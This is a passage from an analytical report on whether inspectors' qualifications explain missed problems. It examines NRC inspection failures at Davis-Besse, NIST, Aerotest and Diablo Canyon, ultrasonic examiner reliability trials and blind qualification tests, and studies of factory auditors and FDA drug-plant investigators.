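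At Aerotest, a smaller research reactor in California, lack of knowledge probably mattered more, and the inspector's ten years of visits did not make up for it. In 2005 NRC inspectors recorded that some fuel elements had deformed and were stuck in the core, and promised to monitor them. In 2007 they closed the matter because the operator planned to replace the fuel. The operator's records that year listed 20 stuck fuel elements and marked another with the word "crack". Aerotest stopped running the reactor in 2010, and by 2013 the NRC had reported damage to 22 elements. The inspector assigned to the site from 2000 to 2010 told the OIG that they had never had training on damaged fuel, and that it was a mistake to close the matter before the operator had replaced the fuel.

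A third case is more like the one at NIST. In November 2022 the University of Texas reported that it had loaded two fuel elements of a type its licence did not allow. It had run the reactor with them for nine months. No NRC inspector had watched fuel handling there in the previous five years.

The NRC's *Response to the Office of Inspector General's Special Inquiry* says that a staff assessment found no gaps in the inspection programme, because existing procedures already covered the root causes of the NIST accident. The written procedures did cover them. They encouraged inspectors to watch fuel movements and told them to check whether the operator had resolved problems with fuel. But the inspectors had not watched the latch checks or followed up the log entries, so the response supports the OIG's criticism of how they did the work.

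The staff had better arguments on other points. Research reactors change their plans often, which makes visits hard to time, and the law requires the NRC to regulate them as lightly as safety allows. Inspectors may also spend more hours than a procedure lists, though this doesn't help much if four people have 30 reactors to visit.

The NRC staff found no gaps but still planned to improve inspectors' training by 31 October 2024, teaching them more about the early signs of fuel damage and how to recognise a poor safety culture at a site. This training would have been useful at Aerotest. At NIST, operators had already written down that the fuel was not latched, so the staff's promise to schedule more visits during refuelling looks more valuable there.

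### Diablo Canyon

On 23 July 2020, an operator at Diablo Canyon noticed water dripping from a pipe in the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup supply for cooling the reactor. Rain had got in through damaged insulation and corroded the pipe from the outside, leaving a hole a sixteenth of an inch wide. Three months earlier, the resident inspectors had reported a complete walkdown of the system and found nothing wrong.

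*The NRC's Oversight of the Auxiliary Feedwater System at Diablo Canyon* (2022), from the NRC's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), compared the inspection report with the plant's electronic door records. Nobody had entered the Unit 2 pipe rack, where the pipe later leaked, during the April inspection. The inspectors had spent seven minutes in the matching area of Unit 1. The OIG also concluded that the inspectors should have noticed the damaged insulation on their regular tours. It did not report whether they were certified.

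NRC staff rejected most of this in their *Assessment of the Office of Inspector General Event Inquiry*. They agreed that nobody had entered the pipe rack during the April inspection, but pointed out that inspectors had been there in January, February, March, June and July. The pandemic had just begun, and the NRC had told inspectors to do as much as they could remotely. The staff also corrected the OIG, saying that the reactor had shut down on 17 July because of an unrelated hydrogen leak and that the plant had received a Green finding, not a notice of violation.

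In *Reply to the NRC's Response* (Feitel, 2022), the inspector general accepted the correction about the notice of violation but defended the statement about the shutdown, because the reactor had moved from "hot standby" to "hot shutdown" on 23 July. This disagreement is mostly about terminology and does not change what the inspectors missed.

The two sides also disagreed about how long the inspection had taken. The OIG counted only time near the equipment, while the staff also counted time spent reading documents and talking to engineers. The procedure budgets 12 hours, but NRC officials gave the OIG different accounts of whether that is for one reactor or for the whole inspection.

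| Time counted | Hours | Share if 12 hours cover both reactors | Share if each reactor needs 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the equipment | 5 | 42% | 21% |
| All inspection work | 9.5 | 79% | 40% |

The staff's total is reasonable for judging workload, but the OIG's is more relevant to this leak, because inspectors could not have found damaged insulation by searching a database. However, more hours in April might not have helped. The damage was long-standing, and inspectors had visited the pipe rack in each of the three months before the inspection without reporting it, so the same people would probably not have reported it after another visit either.

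It is unclear whether inspectors should have recognised the damage as a warning. Officials who saw photographs after the leak told the OIG that the insulation looked as if someone had stepped on it. One said inspectors had no training in degraded insulation. A senior regional official thought the inspector should "probably" have questioned it, and another said such damage was common at power plants.

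NRC staff argued that dents in the metal covering over pipe insulation rarely mean the pipe underneath has corroded. Inspectors are not allowed to remove insulation, and they need evidence of corrosion before they can require the plant to evaluate whether the system still works. If most dents are harmless, training inspectors to report every one would produce many false alarms for each corroded pipe.

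Inspectors can still question a plant's decisions without proof of corrosion. At Davis-Besse in December 1998, plant staff had found a small leak at a valve and did not plan to remove the insulation to look for corrosion. After an inspector questioned this, workers removed it and found a second leak running most of the way around a joint. Unlike the Diablo Canyon inspectors, this inspector had a visible leak to point to.

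The staff found no evidence that inspectors should reasonably have discovered the corrosion before the pipe leaked, but still recommended training on corrosion under insulation and a review of what inspectors must learn to qualify. The NRC said in its *Response to the April 8, 2022, Letter Regarding OIG Report* that it would not re-examine earlier inspection reports, because the inspectors had followed policy. It missed a chance to compare door records with reported walkdowns at several plants. The comparison would have shown how often inspectors skipped rooms, which is much more useful to know than whether they should have found the corrosion on one pipe.

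### Comparing the causes

| Case | Inspectors' qualifications | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Two residents not certified on arrival, but certified later | Not acting on what they saw | No training in boric acid corrosion; too few staff and hours |
| San Onofre | Some still in training on reviewing plant changes | Lack of knowledge | Unclear guidance |
| NIST | Apparently qualified | Not watching latch checks | Not following up log entries; too little time |
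| Aerotest | Not reported | Not acting on stuck fuel | No training in damaged fuel; not watching fuel inspections |
| Diablo Canyon | Not reported | Not recognising damaged insulation (disputed) | Pipe rack not entered in April; too little time (disputed) |

The causes overlap, so sorting each case under one heading is partly a matter of judgement. The senior resident at Davis-Besse failed to act on the deposits because he did not know they could be dangerous, so his case could also count as lack of knowledge. At NIST, lack of time led inspectors to skim the logs and was part of the reason they did not watch the work.

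Still, the inspectors mostly lacked very specific knowledge, about boric acid on hot steel, swollen fuel or wet insulation. The general certificate probably did not cover these subjects, and at Davis-Besse it certainly did not. A resident there who had passed every examination in Chapter 1245 would have been no better prepared for the deposits on the lid. These cases are therefore better evidence of what a certificate should cover than of whether inspectors should have one.

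Adding subjects to inspectors' training has limits, because no course can cover every way a plant can fail. The NRC planned or recommended new training after all of these cases, usually on what had just gone wrong. After Davis-Besse, the task force recommended training on boric acid corrosion. By 2020, inspectors were learning about corrosion in general but not about corrosion under insulation.

The recommendations are also poor evidence of what caused each failure. At Diablo Canyon, the staff recommended training even though they thought the inspectors had acted reasonably. Agencies would probably recommend training whatever the cause, because it costs less than hiring inspectors and recommending it does not require anyone to admit a mistake.

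### Hindsight and selection

A dent in a pipe's insulation looks like an obvious warning once people know that the pipe leaked, but before the leak it was one of many dents. Similarly, the boric acid report at Davis-Besse was one of thousands that the plant's staff wrote in a typical year. A reviewer who already knows about the cavity can pick out the few documents that pointed to it, which an inspector at the time could not do.

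Hindsight probably matters most at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, where the warning signs were ambiguous. It matters much less at NIST and Aerotest, because an unlatched or cracked fuel element is clearly a problem even without knowing about a later accident. Davis-Besse is somewhere in between. Failing to act on white crystals alone might have been excusable, but the inspectors also knew about the rust in the filters.

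Reviewers could test for hindsight bias by mixing the original records with records from plants that had no trouble, then giving them all to inspectors who do not know what happened. If most of the inspectors picked out the Davis-Besse report, the senior resident should have done so too. None of the reviews included such a test.

Selection is the larger problem in judging whether qualification works. Reviews follow only those failures that someone discovers and thinks worth investigating. The Davis-Besse cavity was discovered because a nozzle moved, and the OIG began its Diablo Canyon inquiry after receiving allegations. Good inspections are rarely reviewed. The task force described the valve leak that an inspector helped find at Davis-Besse in 1998 only because the plant later had a far worse problem.

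Suppose that inspectors carry out 1,000 inspections at sites with a serious fault, and that qualified inspectors are much better at finding it.

| | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 900 | 100 |
| Fault found | 810 | 70 |
| Fault missed | 90 | 30 |
| Share missed | 10% | 30% |

Reviewers who investigated all 120 missed faults would find that qualified inspectors had missed 90 of them. They might conclude that certificates were useless, even though qualified inspectors were only a third as likely to miss a fault as unqualified ones. To calculate either group's success rate, they would also need to know about the 880 inspections that went well.

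The same gap makes it hard to judge the causes that reviewers name. Inspectors at Davis-Besse had no training in boric acid corrosion, but inspectors at other plants presumably had none either, because the national programme did not include it. Inspectors hardly ever watched fuel movements at NIST or at the other large research reactors. These conditions may well have contributed to the failures, and changing them everywhere might prevent others, but they cannot explain why the damage happened at one site and not another.

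Medical researchers face a similar problem with rare diseases, so they compare patients with a sample of healthy people. Researchers could likewise compare missed faults with a random sample of faults that inspectors found, and they would not need to know the total number of inspections. In the example above, there is one unqualified inspector for every three qualified ones among the misses, but only one for about every 11.6 among the successes. The odds of missing a fault are therefore about 3.9 times as high for unqualified inspectors (11.6 divided by 3).

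Researchers could find some of the missed problems among the NRC's self-revealed findings, but they would have to exclude failures that no inspector could have foreseen, preferably without knowing who had done the inspection. They would also need to know who had last inspected the equipment and what that person was qualified to do at the time. The Davis-Besse task force, which had access to the NRC's files and staff, did not even report when the plant's two resident inspectors had qualified.

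## Ultrasonic examiners tested on known flaws

Ultrasonic examiners use high-frequency sound to search welds for cracks. They work for power plants and contractors, not the regulator, and their task is much narrower than a resident inspector's. But researchers who test them choose the flaws, so they know how many each examiner had a chance to find, which reviewers of a missed problem rarely know. Researchers measured how well examiners detected flaws both before and after the industry changed how examiners qualify.

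In the trials of the 1980s, qualified examiners ranged from excellent to no better than guessing. The industry then adopted stricter blind tests, and detection seems to have improved a good deal. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from examiners learning, weak candidates failing or better equipment. Examiners have continued to miss large flaws, sometimes because the job at the plant differed from the test.

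### How an examiner finds a crack

The examiner spreads a liquid or gel on the pipe next to a weld and slides a probe over that area. The probe sends pulses of sound into the metal at an angle. A crack reflects some of the sound, which appears as a peak on a screen. Harmless features, such as the root of the weld, also produce peaks, so the examiner has to judge which peaks come from cracks. Stainless steel welds obstruct the sound, so cracks are much harder to find on the far side of the weld than on the probe's side.

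Trials usually divide the weld into sections and score the examiner on each. The detection rate is the share of cracked sections that the examiner calls cracked, and the false-call rate is the share of sound sections called cracked. Both matter because an examiner could get a perfect detection rate by calling every section cracked.

### The trials of the 1980s

In a round-robin trial, several teams examine the same specimens in turn. According to the NRC's *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013), American round-robin trials on thick steel in the 1970s gave the first evidence that ultrasonic examination was less reliable than experts believed. The international Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC) followed in three phases between 1976 and 1996. In the second phase, 50 teams from 15 countries examined four large test pieces containing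 120 defects. Performance across the programme varied widely with the people, equipment and procedures.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, ran the main American trials for the NRC. In 1981 and 1982, seven three-person teams from inspection companies carried out about 1,500 inspections on three kinds of steel. The NRC reported that the teams did best on carbon steel with a stainless lining, less well on wrought stainless steel and worst on cast stainless steel.

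Around the same time, examiners missed cracks in large pipes at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State, and the pipes leaked. In response, the NRC required examiners of similar pipes to pass a practical test by finding at least four of five cracks. In 1985 PNNL ran a smaller trial to see whether the requirement had helped. *Ultrasonic Inspection Reliability for Intergranular Stress Corrosion Cracks* (Heasler, Taylor and colleagues, 1990) describes the results for 12 examiners using ordinary manual equipment and three using more automated systems. All but one had passed the NRC's test.

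The laboratory grew cracks in pieces of stainless steel pipe and made pieces of the same size look as alike as possible from the outside. Examiners worked at a bench and were advised to spend about 45 minutes on each piece. Their scores on short cracks on the near side of the weld varied greatly.

| Examiner | Cracked sections found | Sound sections called cracked |
|---|---|---|
| No. 15 | 100% | 8% |
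| Nos. 6 and 9 | 85% | 15% |
| Nos. 3 and 5 | 77% | 0% |
| No. 14 | 69% | 54% |
| No. 11 | 36% | 14% |
| No. 2 | 27% | 19% |

Heasler and colleagues rated an examiner's performance as good if they found more than 80 percent of the cracked sections and made false calls on fewer than 20 percent of the sound ones. Only three of the 15 examiners met both criteria. The results of the three worst (examiners 2, 11 and 14) were not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Each detection rate is based on only about a dozen cracked sections, so the individual figures are rough. Examiner 2's true rate, for example, could have been anywhere from 8 to 56 percent. But the differences between examiners were too large to be explained by chance alone.

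No examiner did well on cracks on the far side of the weld. Some found more of them than others did, but only by making more false calls.

The examiners also held ordinary certificates from their employers. Of the 12 manual examiners, eight were at Level III, the highest level, and four at Level II. Those at Level III averaged 19.5 weeks of training, compared with 7.3 weeks for Level II, but had slightly less experience in nuclear plants. The examiners told interviewers that certification level had nothing to do with ability, but this was only their opinion, and the study did not try to explain why some examiners were better than others. Still, most of the manual examiners were at Level III and there were only three good scores in the whole trial, so the certificate clearly did not guarantee good performance.

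### A crack that an examiner sees but doesn't call

Examiners in the 1985 trial also reported how sure they were about each signal. Their answers make it possible to work out how the group would have scored if it had been more or less willing to call a signal a crack.

| Signals that count as cracks | Cracked sections found | Sound sections called cracked |
|---|---|---|
| "Definitely" a crack | 49% | 11% |
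| "Probably" or surer | 61% | 17% |
| "Possibly" or surer | 73% | 21% |
| Also "probably not" | 76% | 25% |
| Every signal the examiner reported | 84% | 33% |

The third row is the one that matters in practice, because at a plant examiners would have called those signals cracks. If they had called only the signals they were sure of, they would have found about half of the cracks instead of almost three-quarters, with the same eyesight, training and equipment.

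Employers can affect detection without changing examiners' skill. In interviews, eight of the 12 manual examiners expected someone to recheck their work only if they reported a flaw serious enough to reject the weld. Only one expected a recheck after reporting nothing. The examiners generally thought supervisors and plant owners worried more about false calls than about missed flaws. This gives an examiner good reason to leave a doubtful signal out of the report. A test can't correct for this, since a candidate who wants to pass may report doubtful signals in the test but ignore them at work.

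### Did detection improve?

Heasler and colleagues compared the 1985 examiners with six from the earlier trial, who had not taken the new test or its training course. On the cracks both groups examined, they found no strong evidence that the 1985 group was better at telling cracks from harmless signals.

The NRC's *A Comparison of Three Round Robin Studies on ISI Reliability*, published in 2003, was more favourable. It compared the two PNNL trials with a PISC trial of 1989 and 1990, in which 23 teams examined 26 flaws. For each trial, statisticians fitted a curve relating the detection rate to the depth of the crack. In the PISC trial, for example, the average rate for a crack *d* millimetres deep was

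*detection rate = 1 / (1 + e^(0.31 − 0.44d))*

The three curves give the following rates for near-side cracks in wrought stainless steel:

| Crack depth | 1981–82 | 1985 | 1989–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 35% | 66% | 64% |
| 5 mm | 67% | 82% | 87% |
| 10 mm | 95% | 95% | 98% |

The first and last trials differ greatly for small cracks, and the NRC treated this difference as clear evidence of progress. The 1985 figures are much less certain because that trial had few flaws.

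The two analyses reach different conclusions about 1985 partly because only the 1990 analysis took false calls into account. The 2003 analysis left them out because the trials had not recorded them in a comparable way. Examiners who become more willing to call a crack will find more cracks even if they are no better at recognising them. This may be part of what happened between 1982 and 1985, and the 2003 analysis cannot rule it out for the later trial either.

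Test conditions also differed, which probably explains some of the difference in results between the two trials. In the PISC trial, teams kept the specimens for several weeks in their own workshops and could check each other's work. In the 1985 trial, examiners worked alone in an unfamiliar laboratory.

The PISC teams fell into a stronger group of 13 and a weaker group of 10. Most of the stronger teams recorded every signal that stood out from the background noise, while most of the weaker ones recorded only signals above a higher, fixed threshold. This suggests that the procedure mattered at least as much as the person, although the more sensitive procedure may also have produced more false calls.

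### Why a second examination helps less than expected

The trials also showed that some cracks are harder to find than others of the same size. The NRC estimated that two equally deep flaws could easily have detection rates of 20 and 80 percent. In an extract from the PISC results covering ten teams and 15 flaws, eight of the flaws were not found by any team, and four were found by every team that looked for them.

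Suppose that half of all cracks have a detection rate of 80 percent and the other half 20 percent, for an average of 50 percent. Two independent examinations would find 96 percent of the easy cracks but only 36 percent of the hard ones, or 66 percent overall, compared with 75 percent if every crack had a 50 percent detection rate. A third examination would raise the overall figure from 66 to 74 percent, compared with 88 percent if the rates were equal.

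For a plant owner worried about a particular weld, changing the technique is therefore likely to be more useful than sending a second examiner with the same probe.

### From employers' certificates to blind tests

Before 1989, each employer certified its own ultrasonic examiners, usually by following a recommended practice from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. Candidates attended training and took written examinations, and those at Levels I and II also took a practical examination. But the recommended practice contained guidelines rather than requirements, did not call for refresher training, and let each employer set the standard. According to the NRC report on Appendix VIII, minimum competence therefore varied significantly across American industry.

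In the early 1980s PNNL tried to improve detection by training examiners in a better procedure. It gave teams more effective probes, taught them what signals from real flaws looked like and told them to evaluate everything above the background noise. In a blind test afterwards, the teams did hardly any better. This was close to a direct test of training, but PNNL did not test longer training or years of practice with feedback, either of which might still help.

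PNNL concluded that a written procedure could not ensure reliable detection, because no procedure could describe exactly how to tell a crack from the shape of the weld. If neither certificates nor detailed instructions guaranteed good work, the alternative was to make examiners show that they could find cracks. The NRC circulated draft rules in 1984 and presented them at a workshop with more than 60 participants from industry, regulators and standards bodies. The industry agreed that inspections needed to improve but asked to write the rules itself, through the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME published them in 1989 as Appendix VIII to Section XI of its code for boilers and pressure vessels.

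Appendix VIII requires performance demonstration, a blind test of the equipment, procedure and examiner on specimens with known flaws. In practice, the procedure must first find every flaw in a large set, typically 30 or more. Individual examiners then take a shorter test using that procedure. The rules contain much less detail than before on matters such as instrument calibration, because any method that passes is acceptable.

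American plant owners began developing a joint testing programme in 1991. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research organisation, runs it. Examiners must also meet the training and experience requirements in a companion set of rules, Appendix VII. EPRI says their certification is still based on those requirements.

### What finding 8 flaws in 10 proves

The experts who wrote Appendix VIII considered a test long enough to measure each examiner's detection rate precisely, but rejected it because cracked specimens are expensive and the test would have taken too long. They settled for a short screening test, meant to confirm that trained and experienced people had the expected skills.

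Suppose that a candidate must find at least 8 of 10 flaws and has the same chance, *p*, of finding each one. The chance of passing is

*45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰*

The three terms are the chances of finding exactly eight, nine and ten flaws. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| True detection rate | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 | At least 8 of 10 | At least 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
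| 50% | 19% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| 70% | 53% | 17% | 38% | 15% |
| 90% | 92% | 59% | 93% | 74% |
| 95% | 98% | 77% | 99% | 91% |

The 8-in-10 rule reliably rejects candidates who find only half of the flaws, but more than a third of those who find 70 percent would pass. A stricter rule would reject more of them, but it would also fail a quarter of the candidates who find 90 percent. Only a longer test can reduce both errors at once.

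The old rule, which required finding four of five flaws, was weaker still, since an examiner who found 70 percent of flaws would pass more often than not. This helps explain why examiners who had passed it varied so much in 1985. It does not explain the lowest scores, because an examiner who found only 27 percent of flaws would have had about a 2 percent chance of passing. Examiner 2 may have been unlucky in 1985, or the cracks in that trial may have been harder to find. The examiners' own explanation was that they had qualified with a different technique from the one they used at plants.

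The value of a pass also depends on who takes the test. If 90 percent of candidates can find nine flaws in ten and the rest only half, fewer than 1 percent of those who pass the 8-in-10 test will be poor examiners. If candidates are split evenly between the two groups, the figure is over 5 percent. The NRC report therefore recommended checking candidates' training and experience before letting them take the test, and redesigning the test if it was open to anyone. Retakes also weaken the test. A candidate with a 70 percent detection rate has a 38 percent chance of passing once, but a 76 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

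### Limiting false calls

A candidate who called every section cracked would find all 10 flaws. So the test must also include sound sections and limit how many of them a candidate may call cracked. Suppose it has 20 sound sections and allows three false calls. To pass, a candidate must both find enough flaws and stay within the false-call limit. If the two results are independent, the chance of passing is the product of the separate chances.

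| Candidate | Detection rate | False-call rate | Meets detection limit | Meets false-call limit | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good examiner | 90% | 10% | 93% | 87% | 81% |
| 1985 group as a whole | 73% | 21% | 47% | 37% | 17% |
| Examiner 14 | 69% | 54% | 36% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Calls everything cracked | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Examiner 14's detection rate was nearly as high as the group's, but the false-call limit shows that this examiner hardly distinguished cracked sections from sound ones.

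False calls also cost money. The NRC report describes cases in which examiners apparently mistook harmless manufacturing flaws for growing cracks, and plants made expensive repairs they did not need. Repairs to a reactor's pipes also expose workers to radiation, so plant owners have reasons beyond money to avoid false calls.

### Selection or learning

A test can improve a workforce without teaching anyone. Suppose 100 examiners take the 8-in-10 test. Half of them find 90 percent of flaws and half find 70 percent, for an average of 80 percent. About 46 of the better group and 19 of the weaker group will pass. Those who pass find an average of 84 percent of flaws, four points more than the original 100.

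EPRI's test results up to 2001 are the best evidence that selection alone doesn't explain the improvement. The NRC report plots detection rates both for examiners who passed and for everyone who attempted the test. Both curves show better detection than those from the three earlier trials. If the test had only weeded out weak examiners, the curve for everyone should have looked much as it did in the 1980s.

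This still doesn't prove that training improved detection. By 2001 examiners had better equipment and were using procedures that had already passed a demanding test. Employers may have sent only their best people, and candidates probably practised on similar specimens. Practising for a realistic test is a kind of learning, and may be the main benefit of having the test. In 1985 examiners said that the best part of their EPRI course was working on pipes with real cracks and comparing notes with colleagues. They liked the lectures least, and wanted more feedback on how they had done.

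EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008) reports that examiners who retook the test for intergranular stress corrosion cracking passed 57 percent of the time on average. Some of those who failed had probably been lucky the first time, rather than lost skill since. In the example above, only 77 percent of those who passed would pass an identical second test, even if their skill had not changed. The actual rate was 20 points lower, so skills may well have faded, or the original candidates may have been weaker than those in the example.

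EPRI has the data to distinguish between these explanations. It could compare candidates' first and later attempts, and check whether those who practised more in between improved more. The 2013 NRC report noted that nobody was analysing the database regularly any more, and recommended using it to estimate how well examiners perform on each type of component. Such an analysis would be better evidence of whether qualification works than any of the audits of inspectors' training files.

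### Later international trials

By the 2000s, the main concern had moved to welds that join different metals, where nickel alloys were cracking. The NRC and organisations in Finland, Japan, South Korea and Sweden set up the Program for the Inspection of Nickel Alloy Components (PINC). According to the NRC, teams from Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States examined test blocks that imitated these welds and the places where instrument tubes enter the bottom of a reactor vessel, to find out how well various techniques detected simulated stress corrosion cracks.

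A successor called PARENT began in 2012. The NRC and its partners divided it into two parts. In the blind part, commercial inspection companies used established techniques on specimens whose flaws they did not know. In the open part, teams tried newer techniques and knew where the flaws were. People who know where a crack is will usually detect it, so the NRC did not calculate detection rates for the open part. Instead, it used those results to study how accurately teams measured the flaws.

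### Flaws missed at plants

In 2012, workers at the North Anna plant in Virginia were machining the surface of a steam generator weld before reinforcing it when water began to leak out. An ultrasonic examination had just found nothing wrong. PNNL's *Evaluation of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws* (2012) reports that further tests revealed five cracks, two of which went all the way through the metal.

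Missing all five cracks was not just bad luck; something must have made them all hard to find at the same time. An examiner who finds 80 percent of flaws would miss five in a row about once in 3,000 attempts, if each were an independent chance. Cumblidge (2013), in *Notable Failures in Nondestructive Testing*, calculated that the detection rate would have to be only about 13 percent for there to be a 50 percent chance of missing all five.

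The weld had an unusual taper on the outside. According to PNNL's *Final Assessment of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws* (2014), the industry's blind test did not include a specimen of that shape, so the plant's owner qualified the examination with a model made for the site. Cumblidge, who worked for the NRC, lists several other problems:

- The probes used to look for these cracks had not gone through the blind test, and their angle was more than ten degrees off.
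- They could not get a strong signal even from the end of the model.
- Some probes looked almost identical but worked properly from only one side of the weld.
- The plant's own investigation blamed inadequate training and oversight.

The examiners also used team scanning, in which one person moves the probe and another watches the screen. Several examiners in the 1985 trial had told interviewers that they never trusted someone else's scanning when they expected this kind of cracking.

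Sources disagree about whether North Anna counts as a failure of performance demonstration. EPRI describes the examination as performed under Appendix VIII, while Cumblidge treats it as the use of an unqualified technique. Cumblidge has the better argument, because the purpose of the blind test is to discover whether the probe works on that sort of weld. But the test can also be fairly criticized for leaving out a weld that existed at a working reactor.

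At the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, examiners missed cracks in two welds in 1999 and again in 2005. When others found the cracks in 2007, they were about six inches long, and the deeper one went 74 percent through the wall. In 1999 the procedure was not qualified, and the raised surface of the weld interfered with the scan. In 2005 the surface was smooth and the procedure was qualified, but the examiners used an unsuitable liquid between the probe and the pipe and got a poor scan. The data contained faint signs of a crack, and Cumblidge thought the procedure could have found it if the examiners had repeated the scan. They had presumably learned how to get a good scan in order to qualify, so the 2005 miss looks more like carelessness or haste than a lack of ability.

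The clearest failure of a qualified technique was at Diablo Canyon, where examiners in 2008 used a qualified procedure to check newly reinforced welds. In 2013, others using a newer qualified procedure found several flaws that the first examination had missed, including one 16 inches long and one that ran almost all the way around the pipe. The flaws lay at a slight angle, so they reflected little sound back to the original probe. Better examiners might have noticed the weak signals, but a probe that sent sound at more angles detected the flaws more reliably. The NRC then met with the industry to discuss the test specimens.

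These are a handful of known failures among many more examinations, so we can't use them to estimate how often qualified examiners miss flaws. Cumblidge judged that examinations were highly reliable when people applied qualified procedures properly, and much less reliable when people departed from those procedures. That is plausible, but it rests largely on test results, because nobody knows how many cracks missed by qualified examiners have yet to leak or be found in a later examination.

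### Practice and cheaper tests

After North Anna, the industry worked mainly on how examiners do their jobs. EPRI slides from 2014, published by the NRC, list hands-on practice, pre-job briefings, closer oversight and guidance on team scanning. EPRI also reviewed how plants use site-specific models. Most of these measures directly address what went wrong, but the slides do not report any trial of whether they improved detection.

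Hands-on practice is probably the most promising way to improve examiners' performance, because they seldom find out at work whether they were right. A plant does not normally cut open a weld that has passed, so an examiner can miss the same kind of crack for years without knowing. Practice on specimens with known cracks provides that feedback. In 1985 examiners got only about two days of training a year, and less than half of that was hands-on.

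Cracked specimens remain expensive, but recorded data may make longer tests affordable. When a machine moves the probe and stores the signals, researchers can copy the signal of a real crack into the recording of a sound weld. Teams around the world analysed such files in the first virtual round robin, in 2019 and 2020, so no one had to ship heavy pieces of pipe between countries. A test with 100 flaws could separate examiners who find 70 percent from those who find 90 percent almost perfectly, which a test with 10 flaws cannot. But it would test only how well examiners interpret signals, so someone who chose the wrong probe or used the wrong liquid, as happened at North Anna and Duane Arnold, could still get full marks.

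## Training, experience and independence of inspectors in other industries

Studies of factory auditors, drug-plant investigators and restaurant inspectors can separate the inspector's effect on the results from the site's, which is hard to do with nuclear records. The United States has only a few dozen nuclear plants, and each resident inspector stays at one of them, so a large number of findings could reflect a sharp-eyed inspector or a badly run plant. Other industries have thousands of sites, and different people inspect the same site in turn. In one Indian state, researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.

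In these studies, training has a small or mixed effect on what inspectors report. Experience and being new to a site seem to matter somewhat more, and who pays the inspector can matter far more than either. None of the studies compares certified inspectors with uncertified ones. Most count violations, so an inspector who reports more of them may be better at noticing problems or merely stricter.

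### Factory auditors

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met the SA8000 standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes this case and analyses 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The audits covered 5,819 factories in 66 countries and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The study compares audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as their size or industry, cannot affect the results. It also adjusts for how many audits a factory has already had, which matters because the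 average fell from 9.1 violations at a factory's first audit to 4.4 at its sixth or later.

Audit teams reported 2 percent more violations for each additional course in auditing skills that their best-trained member had taken. The courses covered subjects such as labour law and how to spot falsified payrolls. At that rate, seven more courses would correspond to about one more violation per audit, but the best-trained member of a typical team had taken only two or three. The effect also fell to just over 1 percent per course, and could have been due to chance, in analyses that included only teams of two or more or left out each factory's first audit.

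Experience had a more robust effect. Teams whose longest-serving member had seven years at the company recorded 9 percent more violations than teams whose longest-serving member had two. Almost all of that gain came in the first five or six years. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

The study's closest measure of certification is how many team members had trained in the rules of a scheme such as SA8000. Teams in which everyone had this training recorded about 2 percent fewer violations than teams in which nobody did, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 percent fewer to 2 percent more. But these schemes certify factories, not auditors, and it is unclear from the study whether the auditors had to pass an examination. According to the company, the training also influences which violations auditors look for, so it could change what they find without changing the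 total.

The team's gender mix mattered about as much as experience. All-female teams recorded 6 percent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7 percent more. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women, who spoke more openly to other women. Female auditors may also have searched more thoroughly or applied the rules more strictly, and the researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

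Auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They recorded 4 percent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before.

The main threat to all these results is that the company might have sent its best auditors to the worst factories. Its managers said they assigned people by language and availability and made sure each team had a qualified lead auditor. Lead auditors had taken about twice as many courses as other auditors (5.5 against 2.6), so the number of courses may partly reflect whatever got them promoted, but the problem is limited because every team needed a lead auditor. Short and colleagues found no sign in several further checks that assignments had distorted the results.

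### Drug-plant investigators

Investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are more like NRC inspectors, because they work for the government and enforce the law. *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, a draft of *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (2011), covers 14,162 inspections of 3,753 drug plants between 1990 and 2003. The data show which of the 783 investigators carried out each inspection and which courses that person had taken by then. The outcome measured was whether the inspection ended in "official action", which can mean a recall, a warning letter or something more severe, and not the number of violations.

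The effects of the courses varied. Investigators who had taken the course on sterilisation were 26 percentage points more likely to find grounds for official action. Those who had taken the course on making active ingredients were 33 points less likely to do so, and those who had taken the course on pre-approval inspections were 22 points less likely, although the last result is weak. The draft reports no significant effect for the basic and advanced general courses. The trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing summarised early findings from the research as showing that investigators with more training find more noncompliance, which fits the result for the sterilisation course but not those for the active-ingredient and pre-approval courses.

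A good course can reduce findings by teaching investigators that some departures from the usual process are harmless. The NRC's 2015 training on minor issues probably reduced Green findings in the same way. The FDA did not require new investigators to take these courses, so those who took them may also have gone on to do different kinds of inspection.

The study partly addresses that problem by including a separate term in its model for each of the 309 most active investigators, so for them it largely compares the same person's inspections before and after a course. But the draft does not describe any control for the calendar year. If the FDA as a whole became more lenient in the late 1990s, courses that investigators took around then would appear to have made them more lenient.

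Recent practice had a clearer effect. An investigator who had done ten inspections in the previous 12 months was 20 points more likely to find grounds for official action than one who had done five, and one who had done 15 was 24 points more likely. Inspections from the year before that made no difference, or had a slightly negative effect when the model allowed for differences between the most-inspected plants. Skill may fade within about a year, or investigators may be stricter while they are busy. Short and colleagues cite the published version of the study as evidence that more experienced government inspectors are less strict. Long service and recent practice may therefore have opposite effects.

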